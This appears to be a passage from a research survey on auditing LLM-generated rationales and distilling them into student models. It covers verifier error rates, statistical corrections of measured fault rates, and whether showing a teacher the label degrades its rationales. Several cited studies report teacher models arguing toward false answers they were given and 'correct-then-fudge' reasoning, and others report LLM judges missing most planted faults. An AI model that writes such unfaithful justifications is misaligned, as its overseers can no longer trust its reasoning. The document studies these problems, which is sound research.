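A second annotator then judged 50 items, given the question, evidence, answer and rationale but not the verifier's verdict or which rationales had been altered. Of ten corrupted rationales that the verifier had accepted, the annotator marked nine as unsupported or unclear. Of 20 that it had rejected, the annotator marked 19 as unsupported. The annotator also withheld approval from 3 of the 20 rationales that were unaltered or harmlessly paraphrased. The sample was small and deliberately full of difficult cases, but the results suggest that a careful reader who has the evidence can find errors that a model misses, even when the answer is visible.

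Separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale also helped. In a test on 100 questions from HotpotQA, one of the three question sets, a name or date was swapped in each rationale. With a single verdict, the verifier accepted 66 of these items. With separate verdicts, it approved 90% of the answers but only 12% of the rationales, and it marked the rationale as wrong in 54 of the 66 items it had previously accepted. A moderation audit in which raters are asked only "Is this acceptable?" may also miss wrong rationales.

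A rubric also needs a place to record faults that its author did not expect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an LLM judge that monitored a company's food-ordering assistant. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the 125 notes caused a conversation to fail the automatic check, which was not connected to the judge's scores. The judge had detected many of the problems, so an auditor would have learned more from reading its notes than from counting its verdicts.

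A common precaution is to use a judge from a different model family, since a model may share its own family's blind spots. Zhang and Wu repeated the HotpotQA test on DeepSeek's rationales, using other verifiers.

| Verifier | Verdicts changed by corrupted rationales | Verdicts changed by harmless paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34–35% | 1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75–77% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 2% |
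| DeepSeek-R1 | 2–8% | 0% |

Qwen noticed far more of the corruptions than DeepSeek did, but Claude noticed somewhat fewer than DeepSeek, so switching to another model family does not guarantee a better judge. Zhang and Wu think DeepSeek-R1 may work out the answer from the evidence and ignore the rationale it receives. Such a model could judge labels very well and still be almost useless for auditing rationales. Testing it on rationales with planted faults would reveal this before the audit began.

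### Correcting the fault rate for missed faults

Once the auditor knows how often raters make mistakes, simple arithmetic can correct the measured fault rate. Suppose raters catch 30% of faulty rationales and wrongly reject 2% of sound ones. If they read 1,000 rationales, of which 100 are faulty, they will reject 30 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, or 48 in all. The measured fault rate will be 4.8%, when the true rate is 10%.

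To work backwards, let π be the true fault rate, *c* the share of faulty rationales the raters catch, *w* the share of sound ones they wrongly reject, and *p* the share they reject overall. Rejections come from both groups:

*p* = π*c* + (1 − π)*w* = *w* + π(*c* − *w*)

Subtracting *w* from both sides and dividing by (*c* − *w*) gives:

π = (*p* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) = (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.028 / 0.28 = 0.10

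This is the previous section's correction for an LLM judge, rewritten to estimate the share of rationales that are faulty. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and show that imperfect raters can report too high or too low a figure. With these two error rates, the raters would report the right figure if 2.8% of rationales were faulty, too high a figure if fewer were, and too low a figure if more were.

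The weakness of the correction is its denominator, *c* − *w*, which measures how well the raters tell faulty rationales from sound ones. Here it is only 0.28, so every error of one percentage point in *p* becomes an error of 3.6 points in the estimate. The error rates are uncertain too. Following Lee and colleagues, the approximate variance is:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + π²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*<sub>f</sub> + (1 − π)²*w*(1 − *w*)/*m*<sub>s</sub>] / (*c* − *w*)²

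Here *n* is the number of rationales in the audit, *m*<sub>f</sub> the number of planted faults, and *m*<sub>s</sub> the number of known sound rationales used to measure wrongful rejections. With 1,000 audited rationales, 100 planted faults and 200 sound ones, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 10% runs from about 1.5% to 18.5%. If the raters made no mistakes, the interval would be about 8% to 12%.

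More than half of that variance comes from the 200 sound rationales, of which the raters would wrongly reject about four. If the raters actually rejected 3% of sound rationales instead of 2%, the same audit would imply a fault rate of 6.7%. An auditor with weak raters may gain more from training them, or giving them the evidence they need, than from extra readings.

The planted faults must also be about as hard to catch as the real ones. A swapped date directly contradicts the evidence, whereas a teacher's mistake may be a missing step or a subtle misreading of the rule. If raters catch 30% of the planted faults but only 20% of the real ones, an observed rate of 4.8% means that 15.6% of the rationales are faulty, but the correction will estimate only 10%. Planting several kinds of fault, including omissions, makes this underestimate less likely, as does copying faults that people have already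 found in the same dataset.

Planted "faults" that are actually sound cause the opposite error. If one in eight is sound, as in Zhang and Wu's check, the measured catch rate falls from 30% to 26.5%, and the estimated fault rate rises to 11.4%.

Raters' error rates measured on one teacher's output may not apply to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two LLM judges mark answers to biology questions. For Gemma 4 31B, the equivalent of *c* − *w* was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3. Mistral Large also did much worse on Gemma 3's answers (0.09, against 0.38 on Qwen's), so the gap probably isn't due only to Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 belonging to the same family. When Fiedler used a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct a comparison of both models, the result could favor the wrong model with high confidence.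 A developer who changes the teacher should therefore measure the raters' error rates again.

Fiedler finds that another estimator, PPI++, copes better with weak judges. It needs a random sample of the actual rationales with verdicts from someone reliable, such as an expert with access to the site's records:

estimated fault rate = expert's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

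The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert's verdicts. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor. The method also doesn't require planted faults to resemble real ones, but it needs enough expert verdicts to find some real faults.

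If the raters reject nothing, no correction can fix the audit. With *p* = 0, the formula gives (0 − 0.02) / 0.28, or −7%, which is impossible. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering assistant, the automatic check found no failures, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rate of zero can't be scaled up.

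## Does writing with the answer in view spoil a rationale as a training label?

Developers can audit rationales after the teacher writes them, and they can also change how it writes them. One of the main choices is whether to show the teacher the correct label first.

A teacher that is shown the label seldom writes a rationale for a wrong one. Showing the label also keeps hard items in the training set, which is why STaR gives hints. Raters tend to score the results higher too, as they did in the audit of prompts for the Chinese rationales.

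The objection is that justifying an answer is easier than finding one. A teacher model that is given the label "hateful" for the rental comment can start with that verdict and then collect whatever evidence fits it. The student model is given only the comment, so it trains on rationales drawn from p(*r* | *x*, *y*) but has to generate its own from p(*r* | *x*). Raters may find nothing wrong with such a rationale, because the harm could lie in what the student learns by imitating it.

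### The same problems with and without the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this objection. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They used an answer-match filter to keep the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts, then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of solutions.

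| Test | Trained on label-free solutions | Trained on label-conditioned solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the label-free solutions left its score unchanged, while training on the label-conditioned ones lowered it. The label-conditioned solutions were usually shorter, but length did not cause the drop, because the model still scored 95.0% when the researchers trained it on label-free solutions shortened to match.

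The harm is easier to miss in a weaker student. One such student rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with label-conditioned solutions and to 89.7% with label-free ones. A developer who tried only label-conditioned solutions would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect a problem.

The final answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the label-conditioned solutions and 26.6% of the label-free ones. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained one student on the 438 label-conditioned solutions that stated the answer early and another on the remaining 497. The first student scored 64.2% on MATH-500 and the second scored 86.2%. Students trained on label-free solutions to the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so problem difficulty does not explain the gap.

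In each of the 438 solutions, the researchers then deleted the line that first stated the answer. This line typically made up about 1.4% of the text, but removing it raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. A human auditor would probably let the line pass because its answer is correct, but a program can find it with a simple search.

The prompt's wording also made a large difference. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the student scored 90.7%. With two neutral prompts that also showed the answer, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the drop in score therefore came from asking the model to argue toward the answer, and only about one percentage point came from letting the model see it.

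Across eight models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Label-conditioned solutions also hurt performance in programming, where the "answer" was a reference program, but not on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited to tasks where the student must derive its answer. However, the students that took the multiple-choice tests had apparently trained on the mathematical solutions, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of training on label-conditioned rationales for a classification task such as moderation.

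### Rationales for predicting dementia

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* studies a task closer to moderation, because the student outputs a single yes-or-no label. The student predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The input is the person's sex and a list of past diagnoses, test results and habits, each with an age. The data cover 42,566 people, 8,802 of whom later had such a diagnosis. An average record has fewer than 18 of 1,167 possible entries, and usually no single entry determines the answer.

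GPT-5.4 wrote the training rationales. It received each record with the true outcome and had to explain that outcome using only evidence in the record, either in a paragraph or in three steps. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on three kinds of target: the label alone, the paragraph followed by the label, and the steps followed by the label. They also varied the training set size and learning rate, which produced 72 fine-tuned models, and tested each with seven methods of choosing output words, for a total of 504 configurations.

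Their main measure was ROC-AUC. If one person who developed dementia and one who did not are picked at random, it is the probability that the model gives the first a higher risk score, with ties counting half:

ROC-AUC = P(*S*<sub>+</sub> > *S*<sub>−</sub>) + ½ P(*S*<sub>+</sub> = *S*<sub>−</sub>)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The mean score was 0.734 for students trained on labels alone, 0.604 for those that wrote a paragraph first and 0.592 for those that wrote steps first. The best configuration with rationales reached 0.698, below the median for labels alone (0.755). Ten times as much training data helped the label-only students more than those trained with rationales.

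On the same 853 test records, the best student that wrote a paragraph first wrongly flagged 86 people and missed 112 true cases, compared with 26 and 98 for the best label-only student. The first student often treated common risk factors, such as smoking or high body weight, as sufficient evidence. These errors may come from training on explanations of known outcomes, which can be written without finding what separates people with dementia from people without it. A rationale can correctly mention smoking when explaining why someone developed dementia, but many people without dementia smoke too.

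Poor rationales would be a simpler explanation, so the researchers had a clinical expert rate a sample. The average scores for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.00 to 8.67. The paper gives neither the sample size nor the maximum score. The sample may have been small, because the averages for men (8.67, 8.33, 8.67 and 7.83) could have come from whole-number scores on six rationales, and all four averages for women are whole numbers. With only one expert, agreement between raters can't be measured.

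As a second check, the researchers put five worked examples with GPT-5.4's reasoning into the prompts of untrained models. Mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.648, and they take this as a sign that the rationales contain useful information. They did not test examples that had labels but no rationales, so the labeled records alone may have produced some or all of the gain.

The most informative experiment changed only the order of the training text.

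| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B, ROC-AUC | Qwen3-8B, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then the same rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

The same rationales lowered performance when they came before the label but not when they came after it, so their content alone cannot explain the loss. The researchers point to a mismatch between training and use. When the rationale comes first, the student is trained to predict the label from a text written with knowledge of the outcome, but in use it predicts from its own text, which may be misleading. Label-first training avoids this because the student predicts from the record and then explains its prediction, the same order GPT-5.4 followed.

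This explanation fits the recovery, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers never trained a student on rationales written without the label. Those might have done just as badly when placed before the prediction, since the student would still have had to write its own rationale first. The scoring may also have contributed. The risk score was the model's probability for "1" over "0" at the end of its output, and a preceding rationale in favor of one outcome could push that probability to an extreme and make the ranking cruder.

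In a smaller check on cardiovascular disease, with one model and one training run, the label-only student again scored higher on the ranking measure than the rationale-first student (0.669 versus 0.632). But at the standard cut-off, the rationale-first student found 12.3% of the true cases and the label-only student found 2.9%, so the ranking measure does not establish which would be more useful. The records came from the same population as the dementia data, and the researchers did not test the label-first order on them.

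### What a teacher does with a wrong label

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model would reason toward a false answer it was given. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, multiple-choice questions and supplied a randomly chosen wrong answer in place of the right one, then counted how often its reasoning ended at that answer. For comparison, they used the same model with a "soft prompt", a set of learned numbers that prepares it for the task but doesn't contain the answer to the question.

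| Questions | Teacher shown the false answer | Teacher with a soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Science (44) | 59.1% | 15.9% |
| Biology (40) | 62.5% | 12.5% |

The teacher shown a false answer ended at it about four to five times as often as the soft-prompt teacher, which never received that answer and could match it only by accident. The soft-prompt teacher got 47.3% of the science questions wrong, and if its errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the chosen false answer 15.8% of the time. The experiment therefore compares the teacher shown the false answer with chance, and it does not show that soft prompts help a model resist false information. The samples are also small, so the 95% Wilson interval for the science figure of 59.1% runs from 44% to 72%.

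A teacher that will defend a false answer may still write good rationales for true ones. Ma and colleagues themselves had a much larger model write rationales from verified answers for two of their four training sets. Showing the teacher the answer is dangerous when the dataset has labeling errors. Suppose annotators mislabeled 600 of the 20,000 moderation items. A teacher that followed false labels 59% of the time would write arguments for about 350 of them, and the answer-match filter would keep them all. A label-free teacher that read those comments correctly would disagree with the stored labels, which would at least show the developer which items to check.

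When a model has to argue for a wrong answer, its reasoning is sometimes visibly forced. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, wanted realistic examples of schoolchildren's errors for testing tutoring software. They gave word problems with wrong answers to Claude Sonnet 4 and told it to write the work of a confident seventh-grader whose one mistake produces the given answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The model correctly worked out that the package held 10, then subtracted 6 for no valid reason to reach the required answer of 4. The researchers call this fault "correct-then-fudge".

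An LLM judge rated 26,584 such solutions for realism and gave 23.8% the lowest score. That score covers solutions that reason correctly and then fudge the answer, as well as those with broken arithmetic or logic, so the share with the first fault is unknown. The judge gave 67.3% the top score, so it saw no break in most of the forced solutions, although the prompt had asked for mistakes that read smoothly.

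In a separate check, the researchers hid the final answer and had a small fine-tuned model continue the reasoning. It reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the solutions. The small model's errors probably explain part of the shortfall, since it scored only 70.2% on reasoning from the original dataset. Still, many solutions that looked convincing may not have led to the answer they were meant to explain.

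A teacher can adjust its reasoning to fit a correct label in the same way. An entailment check should catch a rationale that supports one label but ends with another, but it would be less likely to catch one that switches labels halfway through and then properly supports the final one.

### Evidence that seeing the label can be harmless

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, studied models that judge whether an image conveys a message such as "Make coffee at home". They had four teacher models write rationales with and without seeing the correct label. The two versions were 91.6% similar on average by SBERT, which compares overall meaning. Similarity was lower on stricter measures, at 40.3% for ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, and 51.4% for a version of BERTScore rescaled to spread out the scores.

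The comparison covers only images that the teacher judged correctly without seeing the label, so the label merely confirmed its judgment. On the other images, the teacher has to justify a label that contradicts its own judgment, and these are the images for which developers most want to show it the label. The similarity score also lacks a baseline. Two rationales about the same image will mention many of the same objects, even if one reasons badly. They could also easily score high if one contained a single early line like the one that did most of the harm in mathematics.

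The training results are stronger evidence. Students that learned to write these label-conditioned rationales before the label reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two classes) of 72.5% to 75.7%, depending on the model. Students trained on labels alone reached 72.1% to 74.6%. Rationale-first training therefore did not cause the large loss seen in the dementia study. It may have helped that the rationales were more varied, with about seven per image, and that some prompts asked for evidence on both sides. The researchers did not train students on the label-free versions, so it is unknown whether those would have worked better.

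Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher specifically to explain solutions that it receives. They scored each explanation by its effect on a student model:

reward = student's grasp of the solution − λ × surprise to a student who has not seen it

The first term measures how probable the solution becomes once the student has read the explanation. On its own, this is label recovery, and the teacher could maximize it by repeating the solution. The second term prevents this by lowering the reward where the teacher's word probabilities, calculated with the solution in view, differ from those of a student that has only the question. A step that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer therefore reduces the reward.

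Training on explanations from this 7-billion-parameter teacher brought a student of the same size to an average of 49.5% on three math and science tests. Training on reasoning from far larger models, filtered and edited by other developers, brought it to 46.6%. The margin is modest, and on one 30-problem test it amounts to a single problem. The teachers also differed in much more than whether they saw the solution. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that knowing the answer always spoils a rationale.

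### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to hide the label and filter the results. This avoided the damage completely in the mathematics experiment, but the main comparison included only problems the model could solve unaided, and developers show the label mainly for problems it can't solve. When the researchers added label-conditioned solutions only for failed problems, as STaR does, the student's score fell by 4.0 points.

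Results from reading comprehension suggest the opposite. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from supplied documents, and also tested it on two similar sets. The figures are percentages of answers that matched exactly.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
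| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| The student's own correct rationales | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| STaR-style rationales, with hints | 51.0% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| ReDiST, the researchers' method | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

The student did better with STaR-style rationales than with its own unaided ones on all three sets. This differs from the result in mathematics, perhaps because a teacher that knows the answer can search the documents for supporting facts, while in mathematics it may have to invent a derivation. The moderation task resembles reading comprehension in this respect, since the comment and the site's rule are both available.

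In ReDiST, the student attempts each question first, and a second model then improves the draft. The second model receives the answer separately only when the draft is wrong, and it then has to correct the reasoning against the documents. An untrained copy of the student reads each candidate, and the program keeps a repaired draft only if the copy can answer correctly from it. When the researchers left the wrong drafts unrepaired, accuracy barely changed on MuSiQue (57.7%) but fell to 62.6% on 2Wiki. So showing the answer was useful here, though the untrained copy's check shares the weakness of label recovery and could favor candidates that give the answer away.

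Developers can also have the teacher write its rationale without seeing the label, then use the label only to check the teacher's answer. When the answer-match filter rejects an item, a person decides whether the teacher or the annotator was wrong. This takes human time on the hardest items, but it prevents the teacher from writing a persuasive defense of a labeling error. If the teacher has to see the label, the mathematics results suggest that a neutral prompt is better than one that asks for an argument leading to the label.

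Label-first training keeps the rationales unchanged but teaches the student to give the label before the rationale. It restored performance on the dementia task, and it suits a developer who needs only labels. It works less well when users read the rationales, because the student has learned to justify whatever label it has just given. If it wrongly labels a harmless comment "hateful", it will probably then argue that the comment is hateful.

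An older method tries to make the student's label depend on its rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, used a 20-billion-parameter teacher that saw the right answer, and changed how it chose each word:

score of a word = log P(word | right answer) + log [P(word | right answer) / P(word | wrong answer)]

Both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. The second part favors words that the right answer makes more likely. When asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher originally wrote that the back is not a fruit. With the new scoring, it wrote that a person with back pain would not be able to pick them. When three annotators checked 100 rationales, the share they judged to support the answer rose from 48% to 63%, although their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.26).

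The researchers then had the teacher write rationales for wrong answers too. In this *counterfactual training*, the student reads a rationale for a wrong answer and learns to output that answer, with a keyword marking the exercise as hypothetical. Because the student can no longer succeed by answering from the question alone, it learns to follow its reasoning, even when the reasoning is bad. On four question sets, this made the student's answers easier to predict from its rationales, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

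SCOTT rewards words that the answer makes more likely, whereas Cetin and colleagues penalize their teacher for words that a reader without the answer would not expect. The first approach should produce rationales that better support the label, and the second should produce steps that a student can reproduce on its own. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same data.

Developers who mix label-free and label-conditioned rationales should record each rationale's type and the prompt used to generate it. STaR stores its hinted rationales without the hint, so an auditor who receives only the finished dataset cannot distinguish them from the unhinted ones. An auditor who also has the record can sample the two groups separately, count how many rationales in each group state the label in their opening lines, and train a student without the label-conditioned ones to see whether it does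 better.
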